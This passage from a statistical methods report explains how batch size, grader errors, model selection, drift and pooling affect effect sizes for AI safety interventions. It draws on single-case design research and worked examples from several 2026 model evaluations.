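The risk difference, the log response ratio and the log odds ratio don't change because they depend only on the overall rates.

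Batch size can even make the weaker of two instructions look more effective. Suppose a second team has a better instruction, which cuts Model A's unsafe rate from 65% to 5%, and tests it in batches of 5. The expected SMD is 2.81, lower than the 3.75 expected for the first team's weaker instruction tested in batches of 20.

An analyst who knows the batch size k can divide the SMD by √k to recover the single-trial value, if the trials are independent (trials that share a scenario usually aren't). The single-trial value can't be recovered from a NAP of 1.00, because many different effects produce it. The analyst would need the individual trials, so researchers should publish those, or at least the counts and the batch size.

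### Pustejovsky's simulations

Researchers who observe children have the same problem with session length. An observer might watch a child for 5 minutes or 20, and a longer session gives a steadier measurement of the same behaviour. Pustejovsky studied this in a simulation published in 2019. The 2015 version of the study covered only nonoverlap indices, and Pustejovsky (2016), in *New working paper*, announced an update that added the within-case SMD and the log response ratio.

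The simulation generated a stream of behaviour in which episodes and the gaps between them had random lengths. It then turned the stream into data using the rules an observer would follow. In continuous recording, the observer measures the share of the session that the behaviour takes up. In momentary time sampling, the observer checks at the end of each short interval whether the behaviour is happening. In partial interval recording, the observer marks an interval if the behaviour happens at any point during it. For brief acts such as hitting, the observer can count them.

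Pustejovsky varied the recording method, the length of the sessions (5 to 20 minutes) and the number of sessions in each phase (5 to 20). The treatment reduced the behaviour by 0%, 50% or 80%. For each combination, he simulated 10,000 pairs of baseline and intervention phases and averaged each index. If the average changes while the behaviour and the treatment stay the same, the procedure must have caused the change.

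Session length could strongly affect the nonoverlap indices when the treatment halved the behaviour. In the supplement to the 2019 article, Pustejovsky gives an example with a behaviour that occurs once every two minutes until the treatment halves its frequency. The percentage exceeding the median, which is the share of intervention observations that are better than the baseline median, averaged 80% with 5-minute sessions and 96% with 20-minute sessions. NAP, a close relative, followed much the same pattern. When the treatment reduced the behaviour by 80%, NAP was at or near its maximum under every procedure. When the treatment had no effect, NAP averaged 50% under every procedure, so the procedure alone didn't create an apparent effect.

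The 2015 version gives a more extreme example for PND, which also depends on baseline length. Pustejovsky found that the average PND for one behaviour ranged from 42% to 94%, although the treatment halved the behaviour every time. Those values range from "ineffective" to "very effective" on the scale that PND's developers suggested. NAP also depended on the recording method. In one condition, it averaged 81% with a momentary check every 30 seconds and 96% with partial interval recording in 10-second intervals.

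The SMD was also highly sensitive to session length. For counted behaviours, Hedges's correction removed nearly all the influence of the number of baseline sessions, but not the influence of how long each session lasted. When acts occur at random at a steady average rate, the variance of the count equals its mean, so the SMD grows with the square root of session length, the same rule as for batches. If an act occurs once a minute and the treatment halves that rate, the expected SMD is 1.12 with 5-minute sessions and 2.24 with 20-minute sessions.

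The testing procedure affected the log response ratio much less. Halving a behaviour gives a true value of −0.69. In one of the least favourable conditions, the average estimate ranged from −0.80 to −0.67 depending on the number of sessions, and the small-sample correction narrowed this range to −0.70 to −0.67. The ratio is less affected because longer sessions make both means more precise without changing what they estimate, and because it doesn't involve a standard deviation. The simulations didn't include the risk difference, but the same reasoning applies to it.

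Partial interval recording is the exception because it affects the log response ratio too, as Pustejovsky notes in the 2019 abstract. An observer marks an interval once whether the behaviour happens in it once or five times, so the record can't fully reflect a fall from five to one.

Safety researchers use a similar rule when they score a conversation as unsafe if any response in it is unsafe. Suppose each of ten responses has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe. About 89% of conversations will then contain at least one unsafe response. If an instruction halves the chance per response to 10%, about 65% still will. The relative reduction is 50% per response but only 27% per conversation, while the risk difference rises from 10 percentage points per response to 24 per conversation, so neither measure makes the two sets of results comparable.

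Averaging doesn't remove procedural sensitivity either. Pustejovsky's supplement shows that if every comparison in a study has the same distortion, so does their mean.

Pustejovsky acknowledges that there was little empirical data for checking the assumptions behind his simulations, and he calls for similar analyses of real studies. He also assumed that the underlying rate of behaviour stayed constant within a phase. Real children have good and bad days, and watching a child for longer on a bad day doesn't average that out, so in practice the SMD may grow more slowly with session length. A fixed AI model that starts every trial in a new conversation fits this assumption better than a child does.

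### The grader

Researchers can't observe an unsafe rate without someone or something to decide which responses are unsafe. Suppose the grader correctly flags a share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. Then:

measured unsafe rate = f + (s − f) × true unsafe rate

If s and f are the same in both conditions, the measured risk difference is the true one multiplied by (s − f). The next table applies this to Model A.

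| Grader | Measured unsafe rate | Risk difference | Log response ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 65% to 25% | 40 points | −0.96 | −1.72 |
| Misses half of the unsafe responses | 32.5% to 12.5% | 20 points | −0.96 | −1.22 |
| Flags 45% of the safe responses | 80.8% to 58.8% | 22 points | −0.32 | −1.08 |

Missed cases don't affect the response ratio because they reduce both rates by the same proportion, but false alarms affect it because they count safe responses as unsafe, and the instruction can't remove them. For Model D, the third grader would report an unsafe rate of 45% in both conditions, so a model that never misbehaves would look like one that the instruction failed to improve.

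Real graders may not make the same errors in both conditions. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested an instruction for models that answer clinical questions. The instruction told the model to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered 300 questions with and without the instruction. A response counted as unsafe if it was overconfident, for example if it gave a firm diagnosis on insufficient information.

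Under the main grader, GPT-5.4-nano, the unsafe rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. It fell by only 13.1 points when a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, applied the same rubric to the same responses. Of the 3,534 responses that both models graded, GPT-5.4-nano labeled 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet labeled safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times.

Physicians who rated samples of the responses mostly agreed with Sonnet. In a set that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, they agreed with Sonnet on all 46 responses they could judge. In a separate sample of 72, they could judge 66. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six responses that most physicians considered unsafe, but it also flagged 45% of the safe ones.

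If that 45% had applied equally in both conditions, the grader would have understated the effect, and the measured fall of 24.7 points would imply a true fall of 45 points. That is hard to believe, because in another sample of 120 responses the physicians called only 6.7% unsafe, while the grader called 44% unsafe. More probably, the instruction made responses look safer to GPT-5.4-nano, so it raised fewer false alarms, and this reduction accounts for much of the measured improvement.

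The instruction did change what the models wrote. Afrasyab tested prompts with the same section headings but different instructions. The unsafe rate was 22.9% with the original instruction, 37.7% with neutral wording and 79.8% when the prompt demanded a definite answer, so the headings alone don't explain GPT-5.4-nano's ratings. Two paraphrases of the original instruction gave almost the same reduction. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size doesn't. The physicians' ratings are a weak basis for correcting the size, since they include only six to eight unsafe responses. The study is also a single-author preprint funded by the author's own company.

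Graders can also distort comparisons between models. Gemini's unsafe rate was 54 points higher when GPT-5.4-nano graded it than when Sonnet did, but for Grok the gap was about 5 points. In an exploratory test with contradictory evidence, the instruction appeared to make Gemini worse when GPT-5.4-nano was the grader and better when Sonnet was. An analyst with only one grader could have mistaken the grader's effect for heterogeneity between models.

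The choice of questions affects the result even when the grader stays the same. GPT-5.4-nano recorded a reduction of 31.6 points on questions from which the researchers had removed clinical context, but only 6.7 points on cases with complete information. Nearly half the questions had context removed. If the five kinds of question had been equally common, the overall reduction would have been about 21 points instead of 24.7.

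Fixed grading rules are more consistent, but researchers still revise them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether AI agents in simulated companies check that a request is permitted before carrying it out. Automatic checks of the company's records determine whether an agent took a prohibited action. When Zhao and Lin extended these checks and rescored the same runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5's unsafe rate rose from 4.8% to 6.2%, while GPT 6 Astra's stayed at 0.9%. The 1.4-percentage-point rise is small as a risk difference, but it is a relative increase of 29%.

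### Choosing models by their baseline

Because models with unsafe rates near zero have little room to improve, the average result depends on which models the researcher picks. In the main DeputyBench test, unsafe rates ranged from 0.9% for GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol to 37.3% for Seed 2.1 Turbo. In a separate experiment, three models were given authoritative facts about the request, and their average unsafe rate fell by 8.1 points. Zhao and Lin report that most of the improvement came from Seed 2.1 Turbo. If all of it did, that model's rate fell by about 24 points. A researcher who tested three models with unsafe rates of 0.9% couldn't have found an average improvement of more than 0.9 points.

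Researchers therefore have a practical reason to replace models near the floor with models that misbehave more, but this changes the pooled effect. The average risk difference for the four invented models is 16.75 points. Replacing Models B and D with two more models like A would raise it to 35 points, even though the instruction hadn't improved. The average log response ratio would barely change, going from −0.74 for the three models that have one to −0.78 for the new four.

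Ratios are steadier here only because Models A and B happen to have similar proportional reductions. If the instruction worked best on the models that misbehaved most, selecting by baseline would change the average ratio too. Selecting this way can be reasonable if the question is about models that misbehave, but researchers should report the selection rule and how many models they excluded.

Selecting models by their measured baseline also introduces a statistical error called regression to the mean. Suppose ten models all have a true unsafe rate of 10%, and a researcher runs 100 trials on each. The standard error is 3 percentage points, so the highest measured rate will typically be about 15% by chance. If the researcher picks that model and gives it an instruction that has no effect, its expected rate in the next 100 trials is 10%, which looks like a reduction of a third. Researchers can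 avoid this error by selecting models on one set of baseline trials and measuring the effect against a fresh set.

The choice of tasks can affect a result more than the choice of models. In another DeputyBench experiment, six agents took a restricted action in 10.3% of runs when the record that should have decided the matter was missing, and in 3.5% when the record clearly denied permission. Excluding Seed 2.1 Turbo, the most error-prone model, changed the difference only from 6.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Excluding four privacy tasks out of 27 reduced it to 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.3. Zhao and Lin chose those four after seeing the results, so the smaller figure isn't an unbiased estimate for other tasks, but the average difference clearly depended on a few tasks.

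### Drift

So far, this report has assumed that only the intervention changes a model's true unsafe rate. Fresh conversations and random ordering make this reasonable for a fixed model. The assumption may fail for an agent with memory, which carries notes from one task to the next, or across training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. It may also fail for a hosted model, because the provider can update it during the test. For this reason, Afrasyab restricts the clinical study's conclusions to the recorded model names and dates.

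Under steady drift, comparing the averages before and after an intervention is biased by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a study has T sessions and the intervention starts at session s. The average session number is s/2 before the intervention and (s + T)/2 from its start onwards. The difference is always T/2. If the outcome would have changed by b per session anyway, the difference between the phase means therefore includes a drift of:

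b × T/2

If Model A's unsafe rate were falling by 2 percentage points per batch over ten batches for some other reason, a useless instruction would appear to reduce it by 10 points. Starting the instruction earlier or later wouldn't change this false reduction, because s doesn't appear in the formula. Chen and Liang point out that choosing the start at random doesn't help if the analyst still compares phase means. A sudden outside change, such as a new teacher or a model update, can also bias the comparison.

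NAP can do even worse. If the unsafe count falls by just one response per batch, every later batch is better than every earlier one, so NAP reaches its maximum of 1 wherever the intervention starts and whether or not it has any effect. Trend corrections such as Tau-U are meant to deal with this, but Chen and Liang note that five to ten baseline sessions usually provide little information for checking a model of the trend.

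AI researchers often have a better option, because they can copy the system they are testing. They can duplicate an agent with its memory, give the intervention to one copy and run both through the same tasks. They can also split a training run at a checkpoint and continue it with and without the intervention. Both copies then drift under similar conditions, although they may still diverge by chance. This isn't possible when an agent is working with real users who can't deal with two versions of it, or when a second training run costs too much.

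### A randomised starting point

When copying is impractical, researchers can fix a list of possible starting sessions in advance and draw one at random. This procedure determines how likely each session is to receive the intervention. Chen and Liang use those probabilities to compare treated and untreated outcomes within the same session instead of comparing early sessions with late ones.

Their example has eight sessions with outcomes 2, 3, 2, 6, 7, 6, 8 and 7, where higher is better. The intervention was equally likely to start at session 3, 4, 5 or 6, and the random draw gave session 4.

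| Session | Outcome | Chance of being under the intervention | Condition after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | Baseline |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | Baseline |
| 3 | 2 | 25% | Baseline |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | Intervention |
| 5 | 7 | 75% | Intervention |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | Intervention |
| 7 | 8 | 100% | Intervention |
| 8 | 7 | 100% | Intervention |

The usual comparison subtracts the average of sessions 1 to 3 (2.33) from the average of sessions 4 to 8 (6.8). The difference of 4.47 includes any drift.

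Chen and Liang's simplest estimator uses only sessions 3 to 5, which could have fallen under either condition. It divides each outcome by the probability of the condition that actually occurred, adds the treated outcomes, subtracts the untreated ones and divides by the number of sessions:

(−2/0.75 + 6/0.50 + 7/0.75) / 3 = 6.22

Dividing each outcome by the probability of its condition compensates for the draws in which that condition wouldn't have occurred. Session 5, for example, falls under the intervention in three quarters of draws. Its treated outcome is multiplied by 4/3 in those draws, so its average contribution across all draws equals the outcome itself. The same applies to untreated outcomes. Each session is then compared with itself, so drift between sessions cancels out on average.

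This estimator varies a lot from draw to draw because it reacts to the overall level of the outcomes as well as to the effect. The baseline-anchored estimator reduces the problem by first subtracting the average of sessions 1 and 2, which is 2.5:

(0.5/0.75 + 3.5/0.50 + 4.5/0.75) / 3 = 4.56

The first term is positive because session 3 was untreated and its outcome was 0.5 below the average.

A third version, the two-anchor estimator, also uses sessions 6 to 8, whose average is 7. It starts with the difference between the two averages, 7 − 2.5 = 4.5. It then corrects this using how far each treated outcome is from 7 and each untreated one from 2.5:

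4.5 + (0.5/0.75 − 1/0.50 + 0/0.75) / 3 = 4.06

The true effect in the example is unknown, so these results don't show which estimate is closest to it. A series with a known effect of zero is more informative. Suppose the outcomes rise from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, whatever the researcher does. The next table gives the result for each possible start.

| Start drawn | Difference between phase means | Simplest estimator | Baseline-anchored | Two-anchor |
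|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 3 | 4 | 8.89 | 5.22 | −2.72 |
| Session 4 | 4 | 3.56 | 2.56 | 1.94 |
| Session 5 | 4 | −1.78 | −0.78 | 2.28 |
| Session 6 | 4 | −10.67 | −7.00 | −1.50 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between phase means is always wrong by 4, and NAP is always 1.00. Randomisation makes the three new estimators right on average, but it adds so much noise that any single estimate can be far off, so the method isn't much use for one case with one draw.

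The two-anchor estimator is the steadiest in this example, but it requires the intervention to reach its full effect in the first session. A sentence in a system prompt may work that quickly, but this is doubtful for an agent that gradually fills its memory with examples of good conduct, so the baseline-anchored version would be safer there. All three estimates cover only sessions 3 to 5, so they wouldn't fully reflect an effect that takes longer to develop.

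The method also assumes that the intervention has no influence before it starts and that one case's starting time doesn't affect another case. Agents that share a memory could violate the second assumption, because one agent's new behavior might spread to the others before their own interventions begin.

Chen and Liang calculate uncertainty from the differences between independently randomised cases or studies, and their formula needs at least three. A single case can't supply a standard error because it provides only one draw. This limit is firm for children, but an AI agent can sometimes start again from the same saved memory with a newly drawn starting session. Repeating this many times would average out much of the noise in the estimate for that agent.

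## Pooling results across a few models

A researcher with an effect size for each of four models will usually want one number for the whole test. Averaging the four is easy, but putting an interval around the average is harder, because the interval's width depends on whether the researcher wants to describe those four models or generalize to models that weren't tested.

### One average, two intervals

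The risk differences for the four invented models are 40, 7, 20 and 0 percentage points, which average 16.75. Suppose a company uses these four models and no others. The only thing it doesn't know is how far luck in the trials affected each result. To get the standard error of the average, the analyst adds up the squared standard errors, takes the square root and divides by the number of models:

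SE = √(6.44² + 3.69² + 5.48² + 0²) / 4 = 2.3 points

The 95% interval is 16.75 ± 1.96 × 2.3, or about 12 to 21 points. (Model D's standard error isn't really zero, but using 2 points instead hardly changes the result.)

Now suppose the company wants to know the instruction's average effect on models in general and regards these four as a sample. Luck in the choice of models then matters too. The standard deviation of the four effects is 17.6 points, so:

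SE = 17.6 / √4 = 8.8 points

The multiplier also changes, from 1.96 to 3.18. The new value comes from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a standard deviation from only four numbers. The interval is 16.75 ± 3.18 × 8.8, or about −11 to 45 points.

Statisticians call the first calculation a fixed-effects analysis and the second a random-effects analysis. Each is correct for a different question. With unlimited trials on the same four models, the first interval would shrink to a point, but the second would still run from about −10 to 44, compared with about −11 to 45 now.

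The second interval includes negative values, even though the instruction made none of the four models worse, because the calculation assumes that effects follow a normal distribution. That distribution is symmetric, so a model that improves by far more than the average makes it more plausible that others get worse. Four models are too few to check the assumption.

### The random-effects model

The random-effects model has two parts:

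observed effect in model i = θᵢ + sampling error

θᵢ = μ + uᵢ

Here θᵢ is the true effect in model i, μ is the average true effect across the population of models, and uᵢ is the amount by which model i differs from that average. The standard deviation of uᵢ is τ, which measures heterogeneity. (In the formula for the between-case SMD, τ described differences between models' baseline levels. Here it describes differences between their effects.)

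The observed effects vary more than the true ones because they include sampling error. A simple estimate of τ² is therefore the variance of the observed effects minus the average squared standard error. For the invented data, that is 309 − 21 = 288, so τ is about 17 points.

The estimated standard deviation is very imprecise when it comes from a few models, as the next table shows, assuming normally distributed effects. The last two columns give the distance from the average to either end of a 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated standard deviation.

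| Models | t multiplier | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Average effect | Effect in one new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.45 to 31.9 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.57 to 3.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

With four models, the estimate of 17.6 points is compatible with a true value from 10 to 66. An analyst can learn almost nothing about heterogeneity from two models. Adding a third model narrows the interval far more than adding a sixth.

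Many meta-analysis programs don't correct for this problem by default. They weight each model by wᵢ = 1/(τ² + SEᵢ²), calculate a weighted average, and use 1/√Σwᵢ as its standard error and 1.96 as the multiplier, as if τ were known exactly. For the invented data this gives an average of 16.0 points and an interval from −1 to 33, which is much too narrow for four models.

The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, named after the statisticians Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp, replaces 1.96 with the t multiplier. It also multiplies the squared standard error by:

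q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² / (k − 1)

Here yᵢ is the observed effect in model i, μ̂ is the weighted average and k is the number of models. The factor q compares the actual scatter of the effects with the scatter that the weights imply. The adjusted interval is −12 to 44 points, nearly the same as the simple calculation above. (With equal weights, the two are identical.)

The adjustment can make the standard error too small when a few models happen to agree closely. On the log odds scale, where Model D has no value, q is 0.55 for the other three models, and the standard error falls from 0.23 to 0.17. Many analysts therefore don't let q go below 1.

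### Predicting the next model

Even the wide interval from −11 to 45 is for an average. A developer who is about to add the instruction to a fifth model needs a prediction interval, which also allows for that model's own departure from the average:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

For the invented data, the interval is 16.75 ± 3.18 × √(288 + 77), or about −44 to 78 points. Some versions of the formula use one fewer degree of freedom, which widens the interval to −65 to 99.

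Much of that range may be impossible for a model with a low baseline unsafe rate. An analyst can avoid impossible predictions by pooling log odds ratios, then using the new model's baseline rate to convert the result.

Pooling log odds ratios creates a different difficulty. The values for Models A, B and C are −1.72, −1.09 and −1.35. Their variance is 0.10, less than the 0.21 that sampling error alone should produce, so the estimate of τ² is zero. But the instruction could still work better on some models than on others. If τ were 0.5, three models would show this little scatter about one time in five, yet the instruction would cut the odds of unsafe behaviour by about 90% in some models and by a third in others.

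A Bayesian analysis avoids estimating τ as exactly zero by combining the data with a prior, a probability distribution for τ that the analyst chooses before seeing the results. A common choice is a half-normal distribution. With a scale of 0.5, it puts about 95% of its probability on values of τ below 1. For a new model with a baseline unsafe rate of 50%, the analysis with this prior gives a 95% prediction interval of about 8% to 40% for the unsafe rate with the instruction.

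But three models provide too little data to outweigh the prior. Doubling the prior's scale to 1 widens the forecast to about 5% to 53%, a range that includes the possibility that the new model might get slightly worse. Analysts who use a prior should show results under at least two priors, and preferably justify their choice with earlier tests of similar interventions.

Counting the models that improved (a two-sided sign test) avoids most of these assumptions, but it can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with fewer than six models, however large the effects are. If an intervention does nothing, each model is equally likely to get better or worse, so the chance that all k models move in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.125 for four models, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. The usual version of the test drops ties, so Model D doesn't count and the invented test has a p-value of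 0.25.

### Weights

Meta-analysts usually weight each estimate by 1 divided by its squared standard error, so more precise estimates count more. These inverse-variance weights work well when a small standard error simply means that a study collected more data. In a typical safety test, every model gets the same number of trials, so the standard errors differ for other reasons, including the size of the effect.

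The next table compares simple averages with inverse-variance averages that leave out τ.

| Effect size | Simple average | Inverse-variance average | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 16.75 points | 1.9 points | Model D, 89% |
| NAP | 0.825 | about 0.95 | Models A and C, about 90% together |
| Within-case SMD | 1.99 | 1.43 | Model B, 66% |
| Log response ratio | −0.74 | −0.35 | Model C, 86% |

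Model D's standard error for the risk difference is zero, which would give it infinite weight, so the calculation adds half a response to each of its counts. Model D still gets 89% of the weight because a rate near zero varies little by chance. The pooled effect is therefore close to zero and almost entirely reflects Model D, which had nothing to improve.

NAP has a small standard error when it is near its maximum, so the models with the highest values get the most weight and the average is too high. The standard error of the within-case SMD increases with the size of the effect, so large effects get little weight and the average is too low.

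Chen and Pustejovsky (2022), in *Multilevel meta-analysis of single-case experimental designs using robust variance estimation*, simulated reviews of single-case studies to test which methods handle such problems. A multilevel meta-analysis is a random-effects model with an extra layer, because cases vary within a study and studies vary from each other. It relies on the standard error of each case's effect size, which is often wrong when the cases are people, because successive observations are correlated.

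Robust variance estimation remedies incorrect standard errors. The analyst groups the effect sizes into independent clusters, normally one per study, and calculates the uncertainty from the observed differences between clusters. Chen and Pustejovsky found that multilevel meta-analysis with robust variance estimation worked well for the log response ratio. For Tau, which carries the same information as NAP, an unweighted analysis with robust standard errors did best. None of the methods they tried was adequate for the within-case SMD.

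Their result for the log response ratio may not fully apply to unsafe rates. The ratio is most precise for models with many unsafe responses, and in the invented data the model with the most unsafe responses also had the smallest proportional reduction. The instruction reduced unsafe behaviour by 30% according to the weighted average and by 52% according to the simple average. If each model had the same number of trials, a simple average seems the better default, since it at least describes a typical model in the test.

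Random-effects weights reduce these distortions because every model's weight includes τ². That is why the weighted average of the risk differences was 16.0 points when τ was 17. But the size of the reduction depends on the estimate of τ, and when that estimate is zero, the weights are the same as in the table.

Robust variance estimation doesn't solve the problem of having few models. In its basic form, the robust standard error of a simple average is:

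SE = √(Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²) / k

Here ȳ is the simple average. For the four risk differences, the standard error is √927/4 = 7.6 points, and with a multiplier of 1.96 the interval is 2 to 32. The instruction's average effect now appears significant only because the formula is biased downward. The formula measures how far the four effects are from their own average, and they are always closer to that average than to the true one. The bias is negligible with 50 clusters but serious with four.

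Small-sample corrections remove the bias and use the t distribution, which again gives an interval of −11 to 45. When a few clusters carry most of the weight, the corrections leave even fewer degrees of freedom. The R package robumeta warns against trusting results with fewer than four degrees of freedom, and four models provide at most three. The method is better suited to a review of 20 safety papers, where each paper is a cluster, than to a single paper.

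### Trials that share scenarios

The standard errors so far assume that trials are independent. They often aren't, because researchers run each scenario several times, translate it or write variations on it. If an intervention works well on one scenario, it will probably work well on the variations too.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, in which a model uses a program to do something such as edit a record or filter job candidates. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations associated with harmful calls, then shifted the activations the opposite way while the model worked. Each condition had 800 responses, but these came from only 40 scenarios, each run in five languages with four random seeds. The scenarios belonged to 19 families of related requests.

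To calculate intervals, Bonás and colleagues drew 19 families at random with replacement, kept every response from each family they drew, and recalculated the effect. They repeated this 10,000 times. The table compares their intervals with those from the ordinary formula for a risk difference, which assumes 800 independent responses per condition.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Reduction in points | 95% interval, independent responses | 95% interval, resampling families |
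|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.6% to 14.6% | 6.0 | 2.3 to 9.7 | 1.0 to 10.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 18.6% to 10.9% | 7.7 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 1.9 to 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% to 42.8% | 26.5 | 21.8 to 31.2 | 20.4 to 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.4% to 13.0% | 35.2 | 31.0 to 39.3 | 23.2 to 46.5 |

For Llama-3.1-70B, resampling families makes the interval 2.8 times as wide. Variance is proportional to the squared width, so it is 7.7 times as large, and the 800 responses give only about as much precision as 100 independent ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the interval is only 1.2 times as wide, so an analyst can't correct every model by the same factor.

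If all families are the same size, the factor by which clustering increases the variance is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of responses per family and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same family. PRISM has about 42 responses per family, so a correlation of just 0.16 is enough to produce the factor of 7.7. With that correlation, the 19 families could never provide more information than about 120 independent responses, however many seeds or translations were added. To get more information than that, researchers would have to write new scenarios.

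The family intervals are approximate because 19 clusters are few for this kind of resampling. They also don't account for disagreement between graders, which moved the Llama-3.1-70B estimate between 12 and 39 points in a separate check.

Shared scenarios also affect the pooled average. All the models face the same 40 scenarios, so if that set happens to suit the intervention, every model's result will probably overstate the effect, and averaging over models won't cancel that shared error. An interval calculated as if the models' sampling errors were independent, like the one from 12 to 21 points, would then be too narrow even as a description of those models.

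### Models that share a developer

Models can be related in much the same way. Two models from one developer often share training data and methods, so an intervention that works unusually well on one may work unusually well on the other. If the effects in every pair of models have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of models is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With four models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is 4/2.5 = 1.6. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

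Related models also differ less from each other than unrelated ones do, so their standard deviation understates the variation in the wider population. Allowing for both problems multiplies the standard error by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is √5 here. The random-effects interval for the invented data would widen from −11 to 45 points to about −46 to 79 points. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and four models are too few to estimate it usefully.

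The PRISM results suggest that the correlation can be high. The reductions were 6.0 and 7.7 points in the two Ministral models, and 26.5 and 35.2 in the two Llama models. The researchers didn't apply the intervention to the two Qwen models, which were rarely unsafe, because it had nothing to suppress. The average reduction is about 19 points, with an interval of −4 to 42 if the four models are treated as independent. If the two developers are treated as the independent units instead, the interval is useless because it runs far beyond −100 and 100. Part of the similarity comes from the design, because the researchers derived the intervention for each larger model from its smaller sibling.

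*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each software team had nine agents running on the same model, with one managing and eight coding. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. Another task was to write a news recommender, which scored higher if it recommended less misinformation. The most reliable intervention combined a written safety specification with an agent in charge of safety. The next table shows how many percentage points it added to each team's safety score.

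| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 84.2 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36.1 | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 29.0 | 15.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Average | 35.9 | 9.0 |

Mythos Preview improved most on one task and least on the other, so the models don't seem to have a general tendency to respond to this intervention. If the five models are treated as a random sample, the interval for the average effect is about 0 to 71 points on the sepsis task and 3 to 15 on the recommender. The prediction interval for another model is −51 to 123 points on the sepsis task, although no score can rise by more than 100, and −6 to 24 on the recommender.

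Srinivasan and colleagues report much stronger evidence. On the sepsis task, for example, putting an agent in charge of safety, without the written specification, raised the score by an average of 26.4 points (p < 0.01). They clustered their standard errors on 30 combinations of model and team configuration, which treats one model's results under different configurations as independent. Using the five models as the units instead gives an average gain of 31 points, with an interval from −6 to 68.

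Whether it matters that the models are related depends on which models the result will be applied to. Five Claude models are a reasonable sample for a forecast about the next Claude model. They provide much less evidence about models from other developers, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Variance shares and singular fits

Researchers sometimes report how much of the variation in their results is due to the model. This percentage describes how much the models' average scores differ, which isn't the same as how differently they respond to an intervention. In the same study, model identity alone explained 5% of the variance in safety scores on the sepsis task and 24% on the recommender. Yet the combined intervention's effects varied more across models on the sepsis task, with a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with 5 on the recommender.

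Statistical models that include the AI model as a random effect can hide the same distinction. The simplest kind has only a random intercept, which lets each AI model have its own baseline but assumes that the intervention has the same effect on all of them. A random slope lets the effect vary too, and the slope is what matters for predicting how another AI model will respond.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked six models to copy or invent words and then to say where each word had come from. Splitting the task into several turns reduced copying errors. With a random intercept for each model, the effect was 10.9 times its standard error, based on 1,728 trials. But errors fell in five of the six models and rose from 0% to 14.6% in the sixth. A sign test on the six models gives a p-value of 0.22.

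Ranjan and colleagues estimate that model identity accounts for 36% of the variance in copying errors and 49% of the variance in whether a model named the right source. They call these figures indicative rather than precise because the data come from six models, and they limit their conclusions about the effects to those six. This caution seems right, particularly because four of the six are versions of Gemma 3.

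Software may fail to estimate random slopes properly. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, told nine models that a familiar Mandarin word had a new meaning and then asked them to translate a sentence containing it. The researchers could fit a random intercept for each model without problems, but they got singular fits when they let the effects of sentence context, prompt wording and word frequency vary from model to model. A fit is singular when the software estimates some variance as zero or some correlation as exactly 1 or −1, which usually means that the data can't support such a complicated statistical model.

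Wu and colleagues' main experiment had plenty of trials, with 54,000 responses, but only nine AI models from which to estimate the 24 variances and covariances in the random slopes. They reported the simpler version without random slopes, a common and defensible choice, but its intervals assume each effect is the same in every model. When a sentence suited the new meaning, the odds of a model using that meaning were 8.3 times as high, with an interval of 7.8 to 8.8. That interval is precise for these nine models, but the effect in a tenth model could easily fall outside it.

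### Separate results or a pooled forecast

This uncertainty is one reason not to pool the results at all. Another is that each model has hundreds of trials, so researchers can estimate its own effect fairly well without assuming anything about a population of models. An average may also describe none of the models tested. When Wu and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's use of the new meanings fell by 5 percentage points, while Qwen3-8B's rose by 42 and Qwen3-32B's by 11. The average, a rise of 16 points, does not show that GPT-5.5 had stopped using the new meanings when told to ignore them, while the Qwen models used them almost every time.

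The argument for pooling is that people still have to make decisions about untested models. Developers release new models every few months, and a company choosing a standard instruction can't wait for a study of each one. If researchers publish only separate results, readers will pool them anyway, probably by scanning the results and guessing. A prediction interval at least makes the assumptions behind pooling explicit.

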